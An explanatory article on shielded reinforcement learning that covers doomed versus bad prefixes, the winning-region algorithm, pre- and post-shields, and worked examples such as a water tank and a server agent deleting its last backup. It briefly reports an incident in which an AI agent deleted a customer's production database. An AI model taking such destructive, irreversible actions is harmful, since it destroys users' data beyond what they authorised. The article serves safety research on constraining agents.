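# Doomed prefixes and the winning-region test in shielded reinforcement learning

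## When a sequence of steps is lost before anything has gone wrong

Shielded reinforcement learning is a set of methods for keeping a program that learns by trial and error within a safety rule, both during and after learning. A filter called the shield stands between the program and the world and blocks some of the actions the program picks. Many of the blocked actions would not break the rule immediately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. A controller has to slow the car long before it reaches the edge, because past some point no action can keep it from going over, even though it is still on the road.

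### Agents, rewards and rules

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is a program that, at each step, observes the *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone. The state is the drone's position, the actions are the four compass directions, and the wind affects where the drone ends up. Over many episodes, the agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each move. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount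 factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

None of this prevents the drone from flying into a wall. The agent has to try an action to learn what it does, and some of the actions it tries are harmful. A designer can subtract reward for every crash, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee safety, even after training, when the agent takes only the actions it estimates to be best. In shielding, the designer therefore specifies the safety rule separately from the reward.

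### Bad prefixes

A *prefix* is the finite sequence of states and actions so far. A *safety property* is a requirement whose every violation shows after finitely many steps. Informally, it requires that something bad never happens. Two examples from Alshiekh and colleagues are "the water tank never holds less than one litre" and "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer may still come however long the wait has been.

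Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, give the standard definition of a bad prefix. Each endless run of a system is written as an infinite word, and L is the set of words that the property allows. A finite word x is a *bad prefix* if no infinite word that begins with x is in L. L is a safety property if every infinite word outside it begins with a bad prefix. For example, if L contains only the all-zeros word and the all-ones word, a run that has switched from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 has a bad prefix. Every finite extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, so no later steps can repair the run.

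Rules of this sort already appear in tests of language-model agents. In one case from *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to back up a data file and then delete it, and a long, irrelevant conversation comes before the agent starts the job. The trace is safe if the agent successfully backs up the file before any attempt to delete it. A monitor can check this using only a log of what the agent has done.

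The weakness of such a monitor is that it raises the alarm only when the prefix turns bad, and by then it may be too late to prevent the harm.

### Doomed prefixes

A *strategy* is a rule that picks the agent's next action in every situation it may meet, much like a policy in reinforcement learning. A *doomed prefix* is a prefix after which no strategy can guarantee safety, although the agent may still stay safe by luck.

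After a bad prefix, no continuation is safe, even if the agent and the environment cooperate. After a doomed prefix, a safe continuation may exist, but the agent cannot guarantee one because it depends on the environment's moves. *Variations on Safety* (Kupferman, 2014) uses Lᵘ for the set of continuations that L still allows after the prefix u. The prefix is bad if Lᵘ is empty, and doomed if no strategy keeps the run inside Lᵘ against everything the environment might do. Every bad prefix is also doomed, since no strategy can stay inside an empty set, but some doomed prefixes are not bad. A shield is useful because it can keep the agent from reaching these.

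Suppose an agent looks after a company's server. The server holds one database of customer records and one backup, and the rule is that an intact copy of the records must exist at every moment. The disk is nearly full, and the agent is considering deleting the backup. It could not make another one afterwards, because writing a backup takes more working space than deleting the old one would free. An operator has scheduled the database to be converted to a new format tonight, and the agent has no permission to cancel or postpone the conversion. The conversion overwrites the old records as it goes, so if it fails halfway, the database becomes unreadable.

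Suppose the agent deletes the backup at three in the afternoon. The records stay intact all evening, and the conversion may well succeed, in which case the rule is never violated. So the prefix is not bad. But it is doomed, because after the deletion the agent can do nothing to protect the records. It cannot copy them, stop the conversion, or influence whether the conversion fails.

If the scheduled conversion were removed and nothing else changed, the agent could issue the same command for the same file on the same full disk, and the deletion would be harmless. Nothing would threaten the database, so the agent would only have to leave it alone to keep the rule.

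| Situation | Does a safe continuation exist? | Can the agent secure one? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup kept, conversion tonight | Yes | Yes | Neither bad nor doomed |
| Backup deleted, no conversion planned | Yes | Yes | Neither bad nor doomed |
| Backup deleted, conversion tonight | Yes, if the conversion succeeds | No | Doomed |
| Backup deleted, conversion has failed | No | No | Bad, and so also doomed |
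| Backup deleted, conversion has succeeded | Yes | Yes | Neither bad nor doomed |

The prefix in the third row is doomed even if the conversion succeeds 999 times in a thousand, because the definition treats the environment as an opponent who may make any move open to it. Kupferman notes that in the underlying game, if the agent has no strategy that guarantees the property, the environment has one that guarantees its violation. A format conversion is not actually an adversary, and Könighofer and colleagues concede that giving improbable and likely events the same weight may be overly conservative. However, the resulting guarantee requires no estimate of the odds.

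In the last row, the prefix is doomed in the evening but no longer doomed by morning. Although a bad prefix never recovers in this way, a doomed one can, as Kupferman proves with a small example. The rule in the example allows a system to make errors, provided that the environment repairs each one in the next step and the errors eventually stop. A single error dooms the system, since the environment may not repair it. If the environment does repair it, the system can again keep the rule by making no more errors. A run that ends well can therefore include an unsound step, as when the agent wrongly deleted the backup but its records survived the night.

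### The same action, two verdicts

The two versions of the database story differ only in a calendar entry. Someone who inspects the command, or the agent's whole log up to three o'clock, cannot tell the harmless deletion from the fatal one without knowing what will happen on that server tonight and what the agent is allowed to do about it. Doomed prefixes differ in this respect from the rule in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. Applied to the backup file itself, a rule of "no deletion without a prior copy" would forbid the deletion whether or not there was a conversion, so it requires no knowledge of the environment but also blocks the harmless case.

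The verdict also depends on what counts as a possible move of the environment. If the disk under the database can fail at any time, deleting the last backup dooms the records even with an empty calendar. Few people would call that verdict strictly wrong, but an agent held to it could never delete a last backup.

In cloud services, such details can determine whether a user can undo a deletion. Abdelwahab explains on the blog of the cloud provider Railway that when a user deletes a project in the company's dashboard, the deletion waits 48 hours, and the user can undo it in the meantime. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a Railway customer, through the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway first said that it could recover neither the database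 nor any backups. It later recovered the data and then extended delayed deletion more widely. A 48-hour delay leaves the user a strategy, which is to notice the deletion and undo it, but PocketOS had no such delay and depended on what Railway could recover.

Sometimes an agent cannot see the fact that makes its actions unsafe. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that downloads a routine software update from the vendor's official server. Attackers control the server and have signed a malicious update with a stolen certificate, so installing it adds the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Each step looked safe to the agent. Li and colleagues use the case to argue that agents also need ways to recover from harm. The case is also relevant to doomed prefixes, because detecting the danger required information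 about the server that a stricter check of the agent's actions would not have provided.

### Reactive safety and the coffee machine

The formal precedent comes from the theory of reactive systems, programs that run indefinitely and respond to inputs they do not control. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) noticed that the usual definition of safety does not distinguish a system's actions from those of its environment. They proposed an alternative definition, *reactive safety*, and introduced it using the example of a coffee machine.

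The machine has a coffee button (c) and an emergency shutdown button (e). It can brew (b) or signal a failure (f). Two requirements govern it:

- G(c → X(f ∨ F b)): whenever someone presses the coffee button, the machine signals a failure in the next step or brews eventually.
- G(e → X G ¬b): whenever someone presses the emergency button, the machine does not brew from the next step on, ever again.

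The letters G, X and F stand for "always", "in the next step" and "eventually".

Suppose a customer orders coffee, and in the next step the machine accepts the order by not signalling failure, but doesn't start brewing. Nothing is wrong yet, because the first requirement has no deadline and the machine may still satisfy both requirements by brewing ten steps later. But if the customer presses the emergency button now, the machine must never brew from then on, even though it is still required to make the coffee. It could have avoided this only by refusing the order at once, since it cannot stop the customer from pressing the button.

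Ehlers and Finkbeiner conclude that the machine has to answer every order with an immediate failure signal, which makes it safe but of little use. Read literally, their formula also allows the machine to start brewing in the next step, because that fills the order before the emergency button can interfere. On either reading, the losing step is to accept an order and leave it open.

To locate that step exactly, they describe a machine's behaviour as an infinite tree. The tree branches at every step on the environment's input, and each node is labelled with the machine's output after the inputs leading to it. A machine must be able to respond to every input, so its tree contains every branch, including those that no customer ever takes. A property is a set of permitted trees. It is a reactive safety property if every forbidden tree contains a finite path such that all trees with the same outputs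 along that path are also forbidden. The node at the end of the path is called the *violation starting node*.

For the forgotten order, the outputs that matter end with the machine's silence. Whatever the machine does afterwards, its tree has a branch on which the customer presses the emergency button next, and on that branch it breaks one of the two requirements. The doom therefore comes before the press, and it is there even if the press never comes. (Ehlers and Finkbeiner list the node at which the button has just gone down. Their definition compares only the outputs before that node, though, so the verdict is the same whichever button the customer presses.)

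Under the ordinary definition, the two requirements together are not a safety property. If a machine accepts an order and then stays silent forever, and nobody presses the emergency button, it violates the first requirement without ever producing a bad prefix, because at every moment it could still brew. It does produce a doomed prefix, one step after the order. Reactive safety thus covers more than ordinary safety, yet a monitor that follows a single run can still enforce it. Some other requirements on trees can't be enforced this way. Ehlers and Finkbeiner contrast reactive safety with the requirement that a system respond differently to input 0 than to input 1, which no monitor can check because it would have to watch two branches at once.

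Removing every run that contains a doomed prefix from the original requirement produces a stricter one. The doomed prefixes of the original requirement are bad prefixes of the stricter one, so a simple monitor can catch them. Kupferman shows that a system can guarantee the original requirement exactly when it guarantees the stricter one. For the coffee machine, the stricter version is "refuse or brew at once". For the server, it is "never delete the only backup while a conversion that you cannot cancel is pending", which the agent can check at three in the afternoon. However, working out the stricter version can take a lot of computation, because the automaton that represents it may have a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the original formula.

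### Other names for the same thing

"Doomed prefix" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Kupferman calls it a "system bad prefix", a definition she takes from her work with Sigal Weiner. Their paper *Environment-friendly safety* (2013) built on Ehlers and Finkbeiner's idea and restated it in terms of strategies. Papers on games and shields usually apply the idea to states instead of histories and speak of *losing* states. Könighofer and colleagues call a state *unsafe* if the violation has occurred there, and *dangerous* if the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. All the other states form the *winning region*, from which the agent has a strategy that keeps it safe whatever the environment does.

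The word "safe" is used in two senses. Alshiekh and colleagues call a state of a game safe if the rule permits the agent to visit it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that people working on such games often call a state safe only if it lies in the winning region. On the afternoon of the deletion, the server is safe in the first sense but not in the second.

States can replace histories only if they record everything in the past that still matters. For the server, it is enough to record whether the database is intact, whether the backup exists and whether a conversion is pending. When and why the agent deleted the backup no longer matter. The three facts give eight combinations, few enough to settle by hand, working backwards from the ones in which the records are gone.

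## How the winning region is computed

In a *safety game*, an agent and an environment play on a finite set of states, some of which are unsafe. On each turn, the agent picks an action, the environment picks one of the responses the model allows, and the two choices determine the next state. The agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state, however long play continues. Otherwise, the environment wins.

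Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, derive the game from a Markov decision process by removing the probabilities. The game keeps only which states can follow each action, meaning those whose probability was above zero. A strategy that wins against the worst responses also wins against any milder ones.

In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) tested shields on a reckless driving agent in the CARLA simulator, where its car and another approached the same crossing. The shields prevented a collision in every scenario they tried, but they were cautious. They often braked in anticipation of a move the other car then didn't make, so a shield could switch on and off several times in one run.

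### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Let Post(s, a) be the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The algorithm starts with W₀, the set of all states that are not unsafe, and then shrinks it in passes:

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : for some action a, every state in Post(s, a) is in Wᵢ }

Each pass removes the states in which every action can lead outside the current set. The algorithm stops when a pass removes nothing. Könighofer (2024) writes the whole procedure as a short loop in her lecture slides, *Reactive Synthesis*.

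The server with its database and backup has eight states. Suppose the agent can delete the backup or do nothing, and the environment can postpone a pending conversion, complete it, or let it fail.

| Database intact | Backup exists | Conversion pending | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Keeps the state |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keeps the state |
| Yes | No | Yes | Removes it in the first pass |
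| Yes | No | No | Keeps the state |
| No | Yes | Yes | Keeps the state |
| No | Yes | No | Keeps the state |
| No | No | Yes | Leaves it out of W₀ (unsafe) |
| No | No | No | Leaves it out of W₀ (unsafe) |

The first pass removes the third state, because the conversion may fail whatever the agent does. The second pass removes nothing, because the agent can stay inside the set by doing nothing in any of the five remaining states. Deleting the backup in the first state may lead to the third state, which is outside the set, while deleting it in the second state leads to the fourth, which is inside.

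A small change to the model shows why one pass may not be enough. If an operator could schedule a new conversion at any time, the fourth state could turn into the third without the agent doing anything. The first pass would remove only the third state, and a second pass would remove the fourth.

### Why one step ahead is enough

The proof that the remaining states are exactly the winning region has two halves.

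The first half shows by induction that every removed state is lost. From an unsafe state, the environment needs no steps to force a violation. Now suppose it can force a violation within i steps from every state outside Wᵢ. If the next pass removes a state, then each of the agent's actions there has a possible result outside Wᵢ. The environment can pick that result and then needs at most i more steps, so it can force a violation within i + 1 steps. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) builds the losing states in the same layers, where layer i holds the states from which the opponent can force a violation in at most i steps. The number of the pass that removes a state is therefore an upper bound on the steps the environment needs to force a violation from it.

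The second half shows that every remaining state is won. Let W be the set that the last pass left unchanged. Every state in W then has an action whose possible results all lie in W. By taking such an action at every step, the agent stays in W and never reaches an unsafe state, because W contains none. *Minkowski games* (2016) proves the same result for games with infinitely many possible moves, and covers this half in one sentence by noting that a player who can stay in the set for one round can stay there forever.

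The algorithm also has to stop, since each pass except the last removes at least one state and there are only finitely many.

A shield can therefore guard against dangers arbitrarily far ahead by checking only the next state. An action is acceptable if every state it could lead to is in W. Könighofer's slides give this strategy as "From W go to W". The agent needs no plan and no memory of how it reached the current state, and it may choose among the acceptable actions by any criterion, such as expected reward.

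Such a loose strategy works only because the agent's aim is to avoid something. If the agent had to reach a goal, it could stay among the states from which the goal is reachable and never reach it, so it would have to move to a layer closer to the goal at each step. Outside W, the environment is the player with a goal, which is to reach an unsafe state. If it picks a response that doesn't bring the play closer to an unsafe state, the agent may get back into W, which is how a doomed prefix can stop being doomed.

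W is also the largest set with this property, because the second half of the proof applies to any set in which the agent can always stay for one more step. Mathematicians call W the *greatest fixed point* of the shrinking operation. A shield that used a smaller set of this kind would also keep the agent safe but would block some actions unnecessarily.

### The order of moves

In the 2017 shielding paper by Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment moves first. They took this version of the game from *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which designs shields for hardware circuits. A circuit receives an input and must produce an output in the same step, so a state stays in the set if *for every input there is an action* that leads back into the set. In the version above, there must be *one action that works for every response*.

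Even with the same rule, it can matter a great deal whether the controller observes its input before or after it acts. Bloem and colleagues use a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road, which has among its rules that both lights must be red whenever an emergency vehicle is approaching. A controller that first learns whether one is approaching can obey the rule and still let traffic through the rest of the time. If it had to set the lights first, it could obey only by keeping both roads on red permanently.

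For a learning agent, the difference is mostly a matter of convention. The agent observes the environment's input, and the effect of an action appears in the next observation. Agent and environment still alternate, but the game of Alshiekh and colleagues starts the cycle at the observation instead of the action.

### The water tank by hand

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, so the level, in whole litres, must stay from 1 to 99. To limit wear, the agent must also hold each new valve setting for at least three seconds.

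The two limits on the agent depend on how far the level can move before the agent can switch the valve again. If the agent opens the valve, it can't close it for three seconds, in which the level may rise by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. From 93 litres the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it may reach 100, so the shield has to prevent the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. If the agent closes the valve, the level may fall by 3 × 1 = 3 litres before the agent can open it again. From 4 litres the level falls to 1 at worst, but from 3 it may fall to 0, so the shield has to prevent the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres.

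These sums cover only three seconds, so the agent must also be able to keep the tank safe afterwards, when it is free to change the setting. At 99 litres it can close the valve, which stops the level from rising. At 1 litre it can open the valve, and then at least as much flows in as out. The 1-litre case depends on the exact numbers in the model. If the inflow could drop to half a litre per second, the environment could drain the tank from any level even with the valve open, and the winning region would be empty.

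The algorithm finds the same limits without these arguments. A state consists of the level, the valve setting, and the number of seconds for which the agent must still hold that setting (0, 1 or 2). There are 99 × 6 = 594 states with a permitted level. In one second the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and falls by 0 or 1 if it is closed.

| Valve | Seconds still to hold | Levels in W₀ | Levels in W₁ | Levels in W₂ |
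|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 1–99 | 1–99 | 1–99 |
| Open | 1 | 1–99 | 1–97 | 1–97 |
| Open | 2 | 1–99 | 1–97 | 1–95 |
| Closed | 0 | 1–99 | 1–99 | 1–99 |
| Closed | 1 | 1–99 | 2–99 | 2–99 |
| Closed | 2 | 1–99 | 2–99 | 3–99 |

The first pass removes six states, the second removes three, and the third removes none, so W₂ is the winning region. It contains 585 of the 594 states. If the agent opens the valve at level L, the level may be L + 2 a second later, with two seconds still to hold. By the third row, L + 2 must be at most 95, so L must be at most 93. If the agent closes the valve, the level may be L − 1 a second later. By the last row, L − 1 must be at least 3, so L must be at least 4.

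The second pass removes the state with 96 litres, the valve open and two seconds still to hold. The agent has no choice during those two seconds. The level may rise by 0, 1 or 2 litres in each second, so there are nine possible sequences. The tank overflows in only one of them, where the level rises by 2 both times. In the other eight, the level ends at 99 or less and the agent can close the valve. The prefix that led to this state is therefore doomed but not bad. If the level rises by less than 2 in the first second, the tank is already back in the winning region.

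Alshiekh and colleagues point out a similar case at the lower end, where the shield has to stop the agent from closing the valve. The tank might not run dry if the agent closed it, because the level might stay the same for a step.

The state includes the number of seconds still to hold because the three-second rule refers to the past, and a state has to record whatever in the past still matters. In the traffic-light example of Bloem and colleagues, a table of permitted outputs is enough for the rule about emergency vehicles and the rule against two green lights at once. A third rule allows the green light to pass from one road to the other only if both lights are red in between. To apply it, the shield has to keep track of which road last had green, or that both had red, so Bloem and colleagues express the rules as an automaton with one state for each of these three situations and an error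 state. Alshiekh and colleagues use a general version of this method. They turn the rule into one automaton and the model of the environment into another, and each state of the game pairs a state from the first with a state from the second. For the tank this gives 602 states, after they merge all the violations into one state and all the cases in which the environment does something the model excludes into another.

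### What the calculation costs

If the states and moves are written out as a graph, the winning region takes little computation to find. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the standard method for a graph in which each vertex belongs to one of the two players and each edge is a move. A simple program would inspect every edge in every pass. On a graph with |V| vertices and |E| edges, it might need |V| passes, which is on the order of |V| × |E| operations.

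A better program keeps a count, for each agent vertex, of the moves that still lead to a vertex in the set. Whenever it removes a vertex, it follows the edges into that vertex backwards. If an edge comes from an environment vertex, the program removes that environment vertex at once, because a single bad response is enough. If the edge comes from an agent vertex, the program lowers that vertex's count by one and removes it only when the count reaches zero. In the tank example, an agent at level 3 with an open valve it is free to close has two moves. Closing the valve may lead to level 2 with two seconds to hold, which the second pass removes, so the count drops from two to one. The state stays in the set because the agent can still keep the valve open. The program handles each edge at most once, so its running time is proportional to |E|.

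The winning region is hard to compute when the graph is large. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015), the report on a contest for programs that solve such games, defines the states as all combinations of values of the yes-or-no variables that describe the system, so n variables give 2ⁿ states. The server needed three variables and had eight states. A server with forty files, each either present or deleted, would have about 1.1 trillion states.

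Variables with more values make this worse. In the crossing scenario of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the model records each car's distance from the crossing, from 0 to 100 metres in steps of two, and its speed, from 0 to 20 metres per second in steps of one. This gives 51 × 21 = 1,071 combinations for one car and about 1.15 million for two. A third car would make it about 1.23 billion. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that the computation needed for a single shield covering a whole group grows exponentially with the number of agents.

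Late sensor readings also enlarge the problem, because the shield has to keep track of actions whose effects don't yet show in the readings. In a second driving scenario, with a pedestrian, Cano Córdoba and colleagues computed a shield in 0.8 seconds when there was no sensor delay and in 119 seconds when the delay was 1.5 seconds.

Some methods avoid writing out the whole graph. *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (2016) represents sets of states by formulas over the variables and computes with the formulas, which helps as long as they stay short. Brorholt and colleagues instead split the problem into parts. In one of their examples, ten cars are in a line, and each car behind the first has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Each of these nine cars gets its own shield, which uses only the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

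At first this fails for every car except the last in line. A car can't stop the one behind from running into it, and after a crash it stands still and can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each shield assume that the car behind won't hit it, which that car's own shield guarantees. The last car has nobody behind it, so the argument isn't circular. In their case studies this cut the computing time from hours to seconds. The method works because the cars depend on each other in a simple order, but somebody has to find suitable guarantees before the calculation can start.

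### Two forerunners

The idea of testing a step by the position it leads to is much older than shielding. Dijkstra (1982), in *The mathematics behind the Banker’s Algorithm*, considers several programs that borrow units of a shared resource, such as memory. Each has declared in advance the most it will need, and may hold on to what it has while it waits for more. A "banker" grants a request only if the resulting pattern of loans is *safe*, meaning that there is a way of granting requests that is sure to satisfy all present and future ones in finite time. Otherwise the request has to wait. (Strictly speaking, this goes beyond a safety property.)

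Suppose a banker has four units to lend to two programs, each of which may need three. The first holds two units, the second holds one, and one is left. If the banker gives the last unit to the first program, that program can finish and return all three, which is enough for the second. If the banker gives it to the second program, both hold two and none are left. Dijkstra uses this pattern to show the danger: if each program then asks for a third unit, both will wait forever. The pattern is doomed but not bad, because neither program has to ask. The lecture notes for NYU's *Operating Systems* (2008) point out that the banker may get lucky and all the programs may finish.

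The banker can check a pattern without building a graph of all possible patterns. It looks for a program whose remaining claim it could meet with the units at hand, treats that program's loan as returned, and repeats this with the others. Dijkstra proves that if this gets stuck, no other order would have worked, so the banker never has to backtrack. Most safety games lack the special structure that makes this shortcut possible for lending.

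The closest forerunner of the algorithm comes from the control of factories and communication networks. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham (1989) describe a supervisor that can prevent some events but not others, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. They call a set of event sequences *controllable* if no unpreventable event can lead out of it. The same condition defines W, but for states instead of event sequences. If the set of permitted sequences isn't controllable, the designer has to find the largest controllable set inside it, which gives the least restrictive supervisor. Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, had already shown how to do this by shrinking the set repeatedly until it stops changing. Ramadge and Wonham (1989) note that the computation is polynomial in the number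 of states, but that the number of states can be exponential in the number of components.

Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate doors for each animal. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to the rooms they started in. The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave its room first. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor immediately shuts the mouse in. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into only those rooms from which it can get back.

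## How a shield turns the region into a check on each action

The supervisor in the maze only closes doors and leaves every other move to the animals. A shield likewise uses the winning region to determine which actions to block, and the agent chooses freely among the rest.

Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for hardware circuits that engineers cannot fully verify because they are too complex or came from another company without source code. The shield reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that risks violating one of a few critical rules. It must do this within the same time step because it cannot halt the circuit or wait for the next input. Building the shield does not require analysing the circuit, so the effort depends only on the rules.

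To test this, Bloem and colleagues planted two bugs in a controller for the traffic lights at the highway and the farm road. One bug made the green light switch straight from the farm road to the highway, without both lights turning red in between, if the last car left the farm road at a rare moment. The shield turned both lights red for that one step and then went back to passing on the controller's outputs unchanged. This shield took a fraction of a second to compute, but computing shields for larger sets of rules was harder. Of nine sets they tried for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection, six took between 0.1 seconds and four minutes, and the other three were unfinished after an hour.

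The shield intervenes as soon as an output would take the system out of the winning region, even if no rule has been broken yet. Waiting another step could be too late, because the next input alone might determine whether a rule is broken, and the shield can change only outputs.

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shielding to reinforcement learning in 2017. A shield can only correct the outputs of a finished circuit, but a learning agent can also choose from a list of permitted actions. They therefore described placing the shield either before the agent's choice, to supply that list, or after it, to correct the chosen action.

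### Before the agent or after it

A *pre-shield* stands before the agent. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The shield reads the current state s and lists the allowed actions.
2. The agent picks one of them.
3. The environment responds with the next state and a reward.

With W for the winning region and Post(s, a) for the states that may follow action a, the list is

Allowed(s) = { a : every state in Post(s, a) is in W }

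A *post-shield* stands between the agent and the environment. The agent picks any action a, and the shield passes on

Shield(s, a) = a, if a is in Allowed(s); otherwise some a′ in Allowed(s)

In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the observation comes before the action, so each action leads to a single state, and the shield checks whether that state is in W.

When the water tank holds 94 litres and the valve is closed, an agent without a shield could open the valve. A pre-shield offers the agent only "keep closed". With a post-shield, the agent may propose "open", but the shield sends "keep closed" to the valve instead. At 50 litres, neither shield intervenes.

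Pre-shields are easy to add to several common learning algorithms because, as Könighofer and colleagues note, these algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies the list through a wrapper around the environment, which marks each action as allowed or forbidden at every training step. If an algorithm has no such version, a post-shield is simpler. A post-shield also works on an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

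When a post-shield rejects the agent's action, it picks the replacement itself, and an arbitrary safe action may be a poor one. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked action that is allowed, and chooses one itself only if none is.

### Correctness

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds of shield are *correct*, meaning that no run of the shielded agent breaks the rule and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action.

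The region W is computed so that an agent in W can always stay in W. If a run starts there, the agent always has at least one allowed action, and the run stays safe whichever allowed actions the agent takes. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so it holds from the first random action of training onwards.

It does depend on the starting point. If a state is outside W and not itself unsafe, its list of allowed actions is empty, because a state with an allowed action would belong to W. Once the last backup is gone and the conversion is pending, a shield has no action to allow. Könighofer and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what to do in such a case. The system could take a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the agent could be limited to the least risky action available.

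When states consist of continuous quantities such as position and speed, a designer cannot check one by one that each state has an allowed action. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a designer can still verify this in advance, even for rules that refer to the past, such as a ban on moving in loops.

### Minimal interference

On the server, a shield could achieve correctness simply by blocking everything except doing nothing. The other guarantee, *minimal interference*, excludes such shields by letting a shield block an action only if that action could lead to an unavoidable violation in some environment that fits the model.

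To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct such an environment, which picks each response uniformly at random from those the model permits. Suppose the agent takes an action that the shield has blocked. The action may lead out of W, and from there an adversary could force a violation within some finite number of steps. Whatever the agent does, the random environment has a small but nonzero chance of making exactly the adversary's moves. Since the model and everything observed so far are compatible with this environment, a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety.

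In the water tank, for example, opening the valve at 94 litres leads to an overflow one time in 27 if rises of 0, 1 and 2 litres per second are equally likely.

The guarantee is relative to the model. If a real tank's outflow never stopped for three seconds in a row, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still block it. With a more precise model, the shield would block fewer actions.

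People may also struggle to understand why a shield blocks an action, because the danger can lie many steps ahead. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses small decision trees, generated while the agent runs, to show which actions the shield allows in the current situation and why the others are unsafe. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

### What the agent learns from a replaced action

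Suppose the agent on the server proposes to delete the last backup, and a post-shield replaces that action with doing nothing. The agent uses the reward it receives to update its estimate of the value of doing nothing. This leaves open what it should record for the deletion, which never took place.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to assign a reward when the shield blocks the agent from deleting the backup. The first is to penalize the deletion, so that the agent learns to avoid it without losing any data. But the penalty only lowers the agent's estimate of the action's value, which does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. The second is to give the deletion the reward for doing nothing. The agent then learns that deleting the backup is as good as leaving it alone, which is true as long as the shield replaces the deletion with doing nothing, so its best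 policy may propose many unsafe actions.

With either answer, the shield has to stay on after training. Without it, an agent trained in the second way might delete the backup the first time it could. A pre-shield also has to stay on, because an agent that has never tried the blocked actions has learned nothing about them.

Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the action the shield chose, because a post-shield can otherwise disrupt the link between actions and rewards that the agent is trying to learn.

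A learning algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes in general also converges under a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another such process for the agent. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, this holds if the shield's method of picking replacement actions does not change over time and the agent can observe the shield's state where that state matters. In the tank, for example, the agent needs to know how many more seconds it must hold the valve.

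### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small simulated tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | Never hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | No violations, and faster learning |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Never hit a wall or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | No violations, and faster learning |
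| Car driving around a block | Never hit a wall | 2 seconds | No crashes, and faster learning |
| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while oxygen is sufficient | Not given | No violations, and no change in learning |
| Water tank | Never overflow or run dry, and hold each valve setting for three seconds | Under 1 second | The best policy, reached much sooner |

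The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of its training. In the 9×9 grid, an unshielded robot given large penalties for unsafe actions ended with a lower reward than both the shielded robot and an unshielded robot with ordinary penalties.

Results also depended on how the shield handled replacements. In the 15×9 grid, the robot found the shortest route only when it ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for those the shield rejected. When it submitted a single action or received penalties, it learned a worse route.

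These tasks suited the method. The models of the two grids were exact, and the rules were short. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator.

Later tests in simulation agree with the main result. Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone that had to avoid a second drone, which they modelled as trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never violated the rule and learned the task much faster. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions. The speed-up is plausible here because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled it. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent generalise.

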